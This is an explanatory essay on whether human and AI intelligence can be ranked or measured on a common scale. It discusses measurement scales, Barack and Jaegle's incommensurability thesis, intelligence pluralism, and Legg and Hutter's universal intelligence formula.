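# Whether human and artificial capabilities can be measured on common terms

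## What a common measure of human and artificial abilities would have to be

Researchers, companies and governments often compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with people, usually by giving both the same test. Suppose a person answers 70 out of 100 biology questions correctly and a language model answers 85. A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then to answer questions. Suppose also that this model's training included most of the public web, and perhaps a page or two about these questions. The model has no body and has never used a microscope. The person has read a tiny fraction of that text, but has a few decades of experience with living things and can make notes with a pencil.

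The model scored 15 marks more than the person, so it got more answers right on this exam, on this occasion. To say that it knows more biology is a further claim, and to say that it is more intelligent is a much bigger one. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which of these claims a pair of scores can support, and some think a person and a model can't be compared in intelligence at all.

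### What a score is a score of

A system's performance is the score it obtains on a test, and its capability is what it can do under stated conditions. A student who has memorised last year's answer sheet performs well without the capability the examiner hoped to detect, while a student with a fever may have the capability and fail. Cognitive scientists draw a similar distinction between performance and "competence", which Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt to machines in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They add that language model researchers mostly use the distinction to discount good results, and hardly ever to excuse bad ones.

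Machines sometimes do badly on tests for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker understands that someone else can believe something untrue. A model that has only learned to continue text may be unable to answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to possible completions show the relevant competence. A single wrong answer is even weaker evidence of inability than a poor test result, because it may come from ambiguous wording, an accident in generating the text, or a fault in the software that extracts the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore reserves the word "capability" for a stable pattern over many similar items.

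"Ideal conditions" can mean different things, though, since a person needs rest and quiet while a model might need a calculator, a search engine and a thousand attempts. A claim is easier to keep track of when it states the conditions, as in "this model, with a calculator and one attempt per question, answers 85 of these 100." An agent's setting is everything outside it that affects its success, which covers tools, instructions, time, training, surroundings and other agents. Training fits this definition awkwardly, since its effects end up inside the agent. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) concedes that the border between capacity and circumstances is blurry. He supposes that somebody with a capacity will use it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, but a shortage of resources can count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign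 that the capacity is missing.

The two test-takers in the biology exam work under different conditions, which their scores don't reflect. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that people, unlike algorithms, get tired. People also can't set aside what they know about the rest of the world while doing a task. Experimenters may also give human participants instructions and practice trials but give the model only the question, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

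A human baseline is the set of results that a stated group of people obtained on the test given to the machine. It matters who the people were, because a score of 70 out of 100 means something different for professors of biology than for passers-by. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers who use a human baseline to give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, and any important differences between the people's test and the machine's. These details leave open the more basic question of what it means to say that a machine has a capability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complain that nobody had properly examined this question, despite the regulatory attention and grant money that capability testing receives.

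### Three things that "common terms" could mean

Someone who asks to compare people and machines on common terms may want a ranking in one respect, an overall ranking, or a shared unit. These are different requests, and much confusion comes from answering one as if it were another.

Things are easiest to rank in a single respect. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that every comparison needs a respect, whether or not the speaker mentions it. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Machines passed people in some respects long ago. The inventor Ray Kurzweil described narrow AI, software for one particular job, as working "at human levels or better" at that job. But *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that narrow AI still appears below people on the linear picture of intelligence,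 because people can do so many other things.

That linear picture is an overall ranking, which requires a way to combine scores for unlike abilities. Suppose a model scores 9 out of 10 for arithmetic and 3 out of 10 for finding its way around a strange town, while a person scores 6 and 8. The person wins by 7 to 6 on average if the two abilities count equally, but the model wins by 7.5 to 6.5 if arithmetic counts three times as much. These weights have to come from somewhere other than the scores. They make no difference to the ranking only in the case of dominance, where one system does at least as well as another on every task considered and better on at least one. Even then, the ranking covers only those tasks.

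A shared unit lets people compare amounts as well as order. They can then meaningfully say, for example, that this year's model is as far ahead of a person as that person was ahead of last year's model. But a unit for one ability does not provide an overall ranking. Words per minute is a good unit for typing speed, which shows very little about overall ability.

Two things are comparable if someone can rank them in some respect, with or without a common unit. They are commensurable if one unit measures both, so that amounts can be compared too. The old example is geometrical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts, the ancient Greeks, who did not recognise irrational numbers, could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side but could find no unit that measured both. With a side of 1 the diagonal is √2, and no length, however small, fits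 a whole number of times into each. So they had a ranking and no common measure. (Modern mathematics has the real numbers and puts both lengths on one scale without trouble, so Chang doesn't count this as a genuine case of incommensurability. It is still where the idea comes from.)

Commensurable things are always comparable, since a shared unit lets us rank them. But things can be comparable without sharing a unit, and Chang thinks several philosophers have gone wrong by arguing from "no single scale of units" to "no comparison". The mistake is easy to make because "incommensurable" has two senses. Some writers call things incommensurable when they can rank them but can't say by how much they differ, and others, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, only when no ranking is possible either. Anyone who reads that human and machine intelligence are "incommensurable" has to find out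 which sense the writer means, because only the weaker claim allows a machine to be "smarter than a human".

### What the numbers on a scale allow

Whether a difference of 15 marks means anything depends on the kind of scale used. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He sorted scales by how far the numbers could be changed without losing information about the things measured.

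An ordinal scale records only order. Geologists number minerals from 1 to 10 according to which can scratch which, but the difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 8 and 9. Any other numbers that kept the same order would work as well. Suppose a person scores 60 on a test, one model scores 80 and a second model scores 90. The first model's lead over the person (20) looks twice as large as the second model's lead over the first (10). If many of the easy questions were replaced with hard ones, the scores might fall to 20, 30 and 70. The order would be the same, but the leads would now be 10 and 40. If the test measures only order, neither pair of leads shows how far apart the three are in ability.

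On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit takes a formula of the form x′ = ax + b, here F = (9/5)C + 32, so 20, 30 and 60 °C become 68, 86 and 140 °F. The second gap is three times the first on both scales (30 against 10, 54 against 18), but the ratios between the temperatures themselves change. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary and doesn't mark an absence of temperature. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the higher is about 10% above the lower.

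The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale, and so are scales of length. On a ratio scale, only the size of the unit is arbitrary (x′ = ax, as in multiplying inches by 2.54 to get centimetres), so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is twice as long in any other unit.

Stevens placed intelligence near the bottom of this hierarchy. Psychologists assess it, he wrote, "on ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales", and they don't need to say what zero intelligence would be. He seems to have remained unsure how well the approximation works. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 table of his that lists raw test scores as ordinal. The table lists standard scores, which give a person's distance from a group's average, as interval, but with a question mark. Strictly, ordinal scores can be summarized by a median but not by a mean, though Stevens himself granted that breaking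 this rule often leads to fruitful results. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers still routinely average ordinal scores, and *On Measurement Scales* argues that the sharp line between ordinal and interval is too crude. The classification is therefore better used to warn researchers about such calculations than to prohibit them.

Any unit of ability would have to be invented, but that is not a reason to reject it, since established physical units were invented too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* treats it as undisputed that the choice between metre and inch, or Celsius and Fahrenheit, is a matter of agreement among people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, make the same point with the history of the metre, which was first defined as a ten-millionth of the distance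 from the North Pole to the equator. (Their text gives the fraction as 10⁻⁵, which would make the metre 100 times too long.) They also mention James Watt's horsepower, which put mills and, later, light bulbs on one scale of power. But agreement can't show that equal steps on a scale are equal steps in the thing being measured. Thermometer makers could use equal expansions of a fluid as evidence. The counterpart for exam marks is much less obvious, and Stevens describes the search for one as the usual problem of psychological measurement.

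### What hangs on it

News stories and company announcements say that a system has reached "human level", and people rely on such claims to judge which jobs a machine could take over or what risks it brings. Romero and colleagues show that the phrase means little by itself. They report that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, human experts in the field score about 70% and the best models score 85–88%. On tests of software agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, they cite a 2025 result in which the best systems reached only 50–70% of human performance. Newer models will have changed both figures, but a "human-level" score would still depend on which tasks were in the test and which people took it.

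The argument for an intelligence explosion, that machines more intelligent than people would design machines more intelligent still, depends even more on comparison. Chalmers acknowledges that it works only if intelligence is a real property and one system's intelligence can be compared with another's. His definitions also require increasingly demanding scales. He defines AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Both need only an overall ranking, provided that "average" means the median. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which compares two differences and so needs something like an interval scale. He also imagines each generation of machines building a successor "10% more intelligent", a percentage that is meaningful only on a ratio scale, with a true zero of intelligence.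 He treats the single measure as a simplifying assumption and later considers how to do without it.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces much of the disagreement among AI researchers to assumptions they rarely state about whether humans and machines can be measured on common terms. The paper places these assumptions on a spectrum. At one end, people will say "X is more intelligent than Y" across species and machines. In the middle, they will say only that X is more intelligent at a given task. At the other end, they consider comparing different kinds of system a category error.

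There are four main positions. The incommensurability thesis holds that no single scale ranks the intelligence of agents who live in different settings. It uses "incommensurable" in the stronger sense, denying that there is a common ranking as well as a common unit. Defenders of a universal definition reply that intelligence is the same thing wherever it occurs. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A third camp would leave "intelligence" undefined and track measured gains in capability across tasks. Romero and colleagues represent the fourth position, which gives each system a profile with a separate score for each ability. The levels on every scale are set by the share of the human population that could succeed at them.

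They differ on two points. The first is whether a score belongs to the system or to its setting. Taking away a person's pencil or giving a model a search engine may change their biology scores, even though the brain and the program are the same as before. The second is whether the same tasks are hard for people and machines. If they aren't, a scale that ranks tasks by human success and failure can tell us little about a machine that fails easy tasks and succeeds at hard ones.

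## The view that minds in different settings cannot be ranked

David Barack, of the University of Pennsylvania, and Andrew Jaegle, of the AI company DeepMind, give the most detailed argument for the incommensurability thesis. In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), they argue against three assumptions that they find throughout AI research and the psychology of human intelligence: that intelligence is a property of individuals, that it is a general capacity an individual carries from one task to the next, and that one scale can measure it in everybody. They consider the first assumption the underlying error. They hold that intelligence belongs to an "agent-in-context", meaning an agent together with the parts of its setting that a task relies on. If they are right, someone who asks whether a model is smarter than a person has left out the parts of each one's setting that the intelligence also belongs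 to.

### Finding the owner of a disposition

Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks. A disposition concerns what something would do. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it, but it can stay fragile for years without breaking. Similarly, a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen, and her past results alone don't capture that. The threshold for having such a disposition is low. A cook whose pancakes are barely edible has the disposition to make pancakes, while a rock has no potential to play tennis at all. Above the threshold, the disposition comes in degrees. Barack and Jaegle prefer this definition to one that identifies intelligence with a particular mechanism, because people with very different brains can be equally good at something, and so, perhaps, can a person and an artificial neural network.

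Intelligence in this sense is close to capability. Much of the argument depends on whether the conditions under which an agent can do something are part of the system or only of its description.

To find out which system has a disposition, Barack and Jaegle start with a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket, connected so that a bulb lights when someone screws it in. They then go through the six smaller systems these parts could form (three single parts and three pairs), none of which would light a bulb. The battery has its own disposition to drive current through attached wires, the wire to conduct, and the socket to pass current on to a bulb, but only the three together have the disposition to light bulbs.

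They turn this into a general test with an idea from the philosophy of dispositions. Philosophers once hoped to define dispositions with conditionals, so that a wire would count as live if and only if it would conduct electricity when a conductor touched it. The philosopher C. B. Martin gave a counterexample, an imaginary gadget he called an electro-fink. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, the gadget senses that a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just in time. The dead wire therefore meets the definition of a live one. In reverse, the gadget makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor comes near. Barack and Jaegle use "fink" for anything that, like the reversed gadget, keeps a disposition from showing itself when it should. A fink can be passive, such as a lack of oxygen in a room, which will make a person pass out even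 if coffee disposes her to stay awake.

Barack and Jaegle accept that a conditional can't define a disposition. They argue that a disposition still implies one:

If a system is disposed to give response R to stimulus C, then it would give R if it were exposed to C.

They defend this against Martin's gadget by reading the conditional as a claim about the wire as it actually is, without the gadget. Finking the wire requires adding something to it or changing it, which makes it a different system.

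An autofink would be a system that has a disposition and also, by itself, prevents the disposition from showing. Autofinks can't exist, because such a system would have to both give and not give the same response under the same conditions. Anyone who seems to have found one has either credited the system with a disposition it lacks or picked out the wrong system. Suppose someone credits a battery alone with the disposition to light bulbs. It lights nothing even when nothing interferes, so it looks like an autofink, and the sensible conclusion is that the battery never had that disposition.

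Barack and Jaegle apply the test to minds using the cases of three men with Alzheimer's disease, adapted from an example by Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Andy Clark. Otto has to walk from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum without any aids. He turns more or less at random, avoiding the traffic and the East River, and eventually gets there because the streets form a regular grid. Notto has a notebook of directions and arrives far more reliably. Wotto goes for a hike in the woods, loses his phone and can't find his way back to the car, because the woods have no grid to limit his search.

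All three have the same impairment, so the differences come from outside them. Wotto, in the woods without his phone, would not navigate if he tried, so either he lacks the disposition to navigate or the system's boundary is in the wrong place. Otto does navigate, but only with the help of the street grid. Barack and Jaegle therefore attribute the disposition to Otto-in-Manhattan. They generalise the point to all agents and all tasks. Agents mostly can't perform tasks unless parts of their setting are present, so "every agent alone is an autofink", and the disposition must belong to something larger than the agent.

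### Fred, George and the machine that beats everyone

It follows that "A is intelligent" is shorthand for "A-in-X is intelligent", where X is a setting to which A has adapted. In another setting, the same agent might manage almost nothing. Tasks also vary with the setting. Allowing a calculator in a mathematics exam makes some skills necessary, such as entering digits, and others unnecessary.

Barack and Jaegle invent two toolmakers to show how this affects comparisons. Fred is a master of the Mousterian, a stone-tool tradition from the time of the Neanderthals. After a long apprenticeship and years of frustrating experiments, he makes the sharpest and most reliable axes of his day. George lives in the year 3000 and pushes buttons in an automated factory that makes tool parts quickly. When his attention wanders, the factory becomes less efficient but keeps running.

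Fred looks more intelligent, because he mastered one of the hardest trades of his time and outdid his peers. But George's tools are much better and require far less effort from him. George would also score higher on any modern aptitude test, since Fred has never encountered formal mathematics or reading comprehension. George would do very badly, though, on a test of foraging, flaking stone and bargaining with Fred's fellow Mousterians.

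One remedy is to remove the difference in upbringing by imagining both men as infants in George's world. Many people would bet on Fred, but Barack and Jaegle think this bet assumes what it should prove. In their story, Fred succeeded partly because only certain families could apprentice their children, and partly because he could submit to authority for many gruelling years. His tolerance for failure might help him in the year 3000, but his early submissiveness and fine motor control might be useless there. Raising both men in George's world would show only how they do in that world, and someone could equally well raise both in Fred's.

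Barack and Jaegle apply the same reasoning to actual tests. Psychologists extract a general factor, g, from people's scores on many tests, and often treat it as a measure of general intelligence. Barack and Jaegle think it measures a specific disposition to do well at intelligence tests in settings like classrooms. Likewise, they think a suite of tests for AI systems defines one more particular task, getting the highest total on that suite, and they take the same view of Legg and Hutter's proposed universal measure. They also think there is no general answer to whether a resilient expert, who does fairly well in most conditions, is more intelligent than a fragile genius, who is superb in a few, because someone first has to decide how much each condition should count.

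An AI that outperformed the smartest person at every task people now do would seem to refute this view, since no choice of tasks or weights could reverse the ranking. Barack and Jaegle reply that such a machine could appear only in a changed world, C′, with technologies, infrastructure and culture that our present world, C, lacks. People in C′ would no longer be the people-in-C of today. The machine would be part of their setting, as the factory is part of George's, and it would be uncharitable to strip people of that setting before comparing them with the machine.

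This is a fair answer to comparisons between the machine and people of an earlier age. It is weaker against a comparison made entirely within C′, where people and the machine share the same libraries, networks and power stations. If an unaided person there does worse at every task, the difference between C and C′ can't explain it. Perhaps the person should have the machine's help, as George has the factory's. But George's factory runs without him, so we would also need to know whether a person with the machine does better than the machine alone.

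### The plant and its carbon dioxide

Barack and Jaegle themselves raise the objection that a notebook or a street grid may be just something a navigator needs, and not part of the system that navigates. A plant, for example, needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide in the air is part of the plant. They call the problem "profound" and admit that the autofink test can't solve it, because applying the test repeatedly picks out everything a disposition needs to manifest, including things that are plainly not part of the system.

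Barack and Jaegle add a second requirement, the specificity condition. For a given agent and type of task, a part of the setting belongs to the agent-in-context only if (i) it is in the smallest system that passes the autofink test and (ii) it is not present across different types of task. Otto can't navigate without oxygen, but he can't play tennis or do sums without it either, so oxygen is excluded. The notebook of directions and the street grid are included. Otto himself is present across all his tasks, which should exclude him too, but Barack and Jaegle reply that the question already assumes some agent and concerns only the rest of the system.

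The condition gives a sensible result for Otto's oxygen but seems to give the wrong one for the plant, which Barack and Jaegle don't revisit. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but not to take up water or shed its leaves. The gas is in the smallest system that passes the test and is absent from other "tasks", so by this rule it would belong to the oxygen-making system. A defender might reply that the rule covers only agents and a plant isn't one, but the objection would return with any agent that needs a special raw material for a single job.

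The condition also excludes things that Barack and Jaegle want to include. They list language among the parts of a human setting, but people use language in nearly everything they do, so the condition should exclude it for the same reason it excludes oxygen. It would count a notebook that held only directions to the museum as part of Notto's intelligence, but not a notebook he relied on for everything. It seems odd that the more a person depends on an aid, the less it belongs to the system. Barack and Jaegle claim only that the condition handles a range of central cases, and they expect others to be troublesome.

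Philosophers have argued for decades over the related question of whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the idea with the example of a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. On their view, a pencil can be indispensable to a calculation without doing any of the thinking. *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, a reply to them, treats the fallacy they charge as merely alleged, and Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind. Barack and Jaegle have an easier task, because they need to show only that the man with the notebook has a disposition that the man without it lacks, not that the notebook thinks. But they still need a reason to call the notebook part of the performer instead of part of the equipment.

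It is also doubtful that Wotto's failure in the woods shows he lacks the disposition. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet can't serve at the moment, but in an ordinary sense she can serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) says that she has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which would require everything to be in place. Dispositions seem to work the same way. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* observes that a vase in bubble wrap is still fragile. Wotto may be like the player without a racquet, and might reach the museum as slowly as Otto does if someone took him to Manhattan.

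Specialists disagree about the wrapped vase. The philosopher David Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic to the things that have them, so two exact duplicates share every disposition wherever they are. On that view Barack and Jaegle's thesis fails, because moving Otto from Manhattan to the woods can't remove any of his dispositions. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck, and say it is instead disposed to break when struck without the packing. They still attribute that disposition to the glass and include the surroundings in the description of what would trigger it, so their view supports Barack and Jaegle less than it may seem to.

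Otto's setting could also be treated as part of the stimulus. Otto alone, without the streets, has the disposition to reach the museum when someone puts him in Manhattan. Barack and Jaegle write this way themselves when they first say that Otto passes the autofink test because he would navigate if placed in Manhattan. They say only later that Otto without Manhattan is an autofink. They also say the battery has a disposition to drive current through attached wires, although the wires are not part of it. If the setting can be part of the stimulus, the autofink test gives no reason to enlarge the system to include it.

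The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal make-up, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Barack and Jaegle make a good case that success at real tasks usually takes a wide ability, but they haven't shown that narrow abilities don't exist or that people can't use them to compare agents. They also don't insist on where the boundary between agent and surroundings lies, and say in a footnote that they are "sanguine" about calling the whole combination the agent. "Otto-in-Manhattan navigates" and "Otto navigates when in Manhattan" describe the same facts, and both include the setting.

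### Whether a setting prevents comparison or only has to be stated

Many properties depend on circumstances and can still be compared. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest, but chemists can rank liquids by boiling point as long as they state the pressure. If intelligence depends on the setting, it might be enough to state the setting when comparing minds.

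Barack and Jaegle can infer incommensurability from dependence on setting only if the rankings reverse as the setting changes. Suppose Fred scores 90 on a test suited to his own world and 10 on one suited to George's, while George scores 5 on the first and 80 on the second. Each does better on the test suited to his own world, so who ranks higher overall depends on how the tests are weighted. A third agent who scored 95 and 85 would outrank both, although its scores also depend on the setting. Barack and Jaegle designed Fred and George so that their rankings would reverse. Only testing can show whether the rankings of people and a particular machine reverse in the same way.

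A defender of this view could answer that there is always some further setting in which the person does better. If the settings are unlimited, this is probably true, and no agent of any kind does better than another in every setting. For example, a newt can live at the bottom of a pond, where a language model is useless however much it knows. This is a good reason to state which settings a ranking covers, but it doesn't make such a ranking meaningless.

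Barack and Jaegle define incommensurability more weakly than the label suggests, as the claim that "any measure of intelligence is relative to an agent and context". Elsewhere they make the much stronger claim that comparisons across agents-in-context are ill-posed. But near the end of the paper they allow someone to say that agent A in setting X is better than agent B in setting Y at one task, or across all tasks with equal weights. They object only that this takes "further machinery", and that no single ranking of all agents, settings and tasks follows. Here they deny that facts about performance produce an overall ranking by themselves. Agents can still be ranked in one respect, or overall with weights that someone has openly chosen.

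They also concede that the problem does not arise for tests in a fixed setting. If researchers hold the training data, computing limits and other conditions constant and run several agents through one suite, they can compare the totals, provided they present the result as a fact about that suite in those conditions. To learn how an agent would do in a human-like environment, they have to make the suite resemble one. The biology scores in the previous section qualify as a comparison of this kind. But fixed conditions can still favour one test-taker. Barack and Jaegle point out that researchers long failed to notice sophisticated thinking in animals because they used test cues quite unlike those in the animals' natural habitats.

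Their concession about contexts is more damaging. If any change of circumstances made a new agent-in-context, Otto with his notebook in the morning would be a different system from Otto with his notebook in the evening, and no one could compare the two. Barack and Jaegle avoid this with an analogy to fitting a line, y = mx + b. Changing x gives another point on the same line, while changing the slope m or the intercept b gives a different line. Similarly, a change in some features of the situation (the variables) leaves the agent-in-context the same, while a change in others (the parameters) replaces it with a new one.

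Barack and Jaegle decline to say which properties are variables and which are parameters, and even describe their view as compatible with treating every property as a parameter. The strength of their thesis depends on this distinction. If time of day, room temperature and the means of entering an answer are all variables, a person and a model may well sit the same exam in the same context, and the incommensurability thesis doesn't rule out comparing them. If everything is a parameter, no two test results are comparable, including two by the same person. A critic of human–machine comparison needs a criterion between these extremes that allows comparisons between two people but not between a person and a machine, and Barack and Jaegle don't offer one.

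### Milder and stronger versions

The philosopher Paul Dumouchel denies that there is a universal scale but accepts that particular abilities can be compared. *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (Dumouchel, 2019) describes human intelligence as a cluster of abilities that people value for their usefulness, and AI as a loose collection of technologies. Because neither is a single faculty, the two cannot be compared as wholes. Comparisons of particular abilities, such as diagnosing a cancer or spotting a cat in a picture, are "always local and partial". Dumouchel is not surprised that machines outperform people in many of them, since people built computers to calculate faster than humans can, just as they built cranes to lift what humans couldn't.

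Dumouchel also shows how a property can depend on surroundings and still allow comparison. In robotics, autonomy is a system's ability to adapt by itself to changes around it. A tiger is autonomous in the jungle but not in a zoo, where it depends on its keepers for food. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous only where there is an electric grid, a charging station and ground it can easily cross. Outside a garden prepared this way, it is less autonomous than it looked. Although autonomy is always relative to an environment, Dumouchel still asks how wide a range of environments a system can cope with.

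Dumouchel disagrees with Barack and Jaegle about humans. He writes that a human being is an individual who can act alone, while most AI is a piece of code that can do nothing without a larger system, such as a bank's data feeds and cash dispensers. Barack and Jaegle would say that humans need a larger system too. Dumouchel attributes the contrast to how designers have chosen to build machines so far, and does not expect AI to be permanently limited in this way.

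His examples in 2019 were mostly systems built for one job, whereas a single model can now attempt a very wide range of tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) acknowledges this breadth but still finds that "human-level" intelligence is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold. It recommends asking which parts of human competence these systems replicate, scale up or bypass. Breadth lets us compare a machine with people in many more respects, but it doesn't determine how much each respect should count.

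The strongest version lies at the far end of the spectrum that Oldenburg and colleagues describe, and they call it intelligence pluralism. Pluralists deny that there is one process that constitutes intelligence in every system. They deny that anyone can understand the many processes apart from the environments and histories that produced them. And they deny that there is a standard for ranking different systems. (Few researchers hold all of this. Someone may believe in a single universal process and still use separate tests, simply because nobody has a workable universal one yet.)

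Desert ants are the main example. They live on nearly featureless ground and find their way home by keeping track of how far and in which directions they have walked. In a forest, where obstacles force detours and landmarks are plentiful, this method would do badly. Pluralists conclude that each way of navigating is best only in its own place and that no strategy is best overall. A believer in universal intelligence can reply that ants and people solve one problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. The pluralist answer is that "path planning" is a description imposed by human observers, and that the ant isn't solving the problem the observer has in mind. (At this point the paper has the ants following chemical gradients, which doesn't fit its earlier account of how they navigate.)

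The pluralists may be right that an ant has no concept of path planning, but a biologist can still put an ant and a robot down at the same distance from home and measure how far from home each ends up. The comparison requires an agreed endpoint and a stated terrain, but the two need not share an inner process or a view of the problem. It would rank them at getting home across that terrain, but would not show which is more intelligent.

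In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call intelligence "high-dimensional and relational" and doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, because human intelligence is already collective. People inherit language, writing, law and institutions that no individual could have invented. They also see something social inside individual machines. In an earlier study, they and their co-authors found patterns resembling a debate among several points of view in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They attributed part of the models' accuracy to these patterns.

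This is a real difficulty for anyone who speaks of "the human level" without saying whether that means one person with a pencil, a person with a library or a research institute. But comparison is still possible, and Evans and colleagues make one themselves. They imagine a Sumerian scribe who keeps the grain accounts without understanding what they do for the economy, and they judge the accounting system "functionally more intelligent than he was", which ranks an institution above a person in one respect. Even when minds differ along many dimensions, one can still be better than another on all of them.

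Oldenburg and colleagues point out another problem with pluralism. If intelligence is whatever cognitive strategy lets a creature succeed in its own environment, then nearly every surviving species has it, including slime moulds, and the word no longer distinguishes among them. Barack and Jaegle mostly avoid this problem because they let dispositions come in degrees, so they can say that Otto navigates better with his notebook than without it. But they need a measure of navigation to say so, and the term "intelligence" adds little to that measure.

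Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists would do better to study other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is in its environment and how innovative it is relative to others. All of these still require comparison. To judge whether a machine is dangerous to people, someone has to compare what it can do with what people can do to stop it, in the settings where they might meet. Oldenburg and colleagues concede that this leaves pluralism with a hard problem, because if no measure that makes sense to people applies to a machine, it isn't clear how they would find out that it had become a threat.

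## The view that one definition of intelligence covers every agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collect definitions of intelligence from psychologists and find that most include an individual, surroundings it doesn't fully know in advance, and some kind of success. They sum these up as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn that into a formula that gives any agent a single number. The number is an expected reward, so if the proposal works, it supplies a shared unit as well as a ranking. Barack and Jaegle think that nobody can rank agents across settings without first deciding how much each setting counts. Legg and Hutter agree that such a ranking needs weights, but they try to get them from mathematics instead of from human interests.

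### What the formula adds up

In the formula, an agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a reward between 0 and 1. Like a treat in dog training, the reward shows the agent how well it is doing without using language. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. The coins, the tossing and the payouts are all part of the environment, so the goal is too. Almost any game, exam or job can be described this way, and the agent can be a program or "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard".

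The score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
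- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The complexity K goes back to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. A short program can print a string of a trillion zeros by repeating one step, but a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. In the formula, every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a K of 10 has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a K of 20 has a weight of about a millionth.

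Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight for two reasons. First, there are infinitely many environments, so the weights can't all be equal if they are to add up to a finite total. The second reason is Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what they have seen. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone continues with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want a measure that, on average, rewards agents for following the razor, though doing so can lead to a wrong guess in a particular case. They imagine a stranger who hands over a $10 note each time a player says "yes", but who will shoot the player at the thirteenth "yes". A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive, but only by luck.

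(Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment can be extremely complex and still pay the full reward whatever the agent does.)

The formula appears to favor neither people nor machines. It contains nothing about hands, eyes, English or school subjects. Legg and Hutter point out that all general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, and conclude that computation is a more neutral foundation than any culture's idea of a clever person.

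Legg and Hutter check their formula on some sample agents. An agent that acts at random scores badly. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards does better than Deep Blue, and it improves further with a longer memory and the ability to look ahead. AIXI, an imaginary agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment, gives more credence to the simple ones that fit its experience, and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

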